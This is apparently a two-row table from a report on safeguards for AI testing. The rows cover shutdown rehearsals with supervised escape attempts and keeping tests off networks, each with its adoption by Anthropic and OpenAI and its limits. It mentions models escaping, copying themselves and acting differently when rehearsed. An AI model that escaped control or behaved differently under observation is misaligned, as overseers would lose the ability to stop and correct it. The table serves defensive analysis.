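| Test the shutdown | Rehearse stopping every agent and cancelling its credentials, and let the model try to escape under supervision | In part. Anthropic's rules include a supervised escape attempt, and OpenAI is building an automatic shutdown | Stopping a model does not recall a copy or undo a break-in, and a model may behave differently in a rehearsal |
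| Keep onlookers away | Keep tests off the internet and off servers that other work depends on | In part. Anthropic's rules keep tests offline by default, and OpenAI is adding a second layer of network controls | No safe distance exists on a network, and some abilities can only be measured with a live connection |
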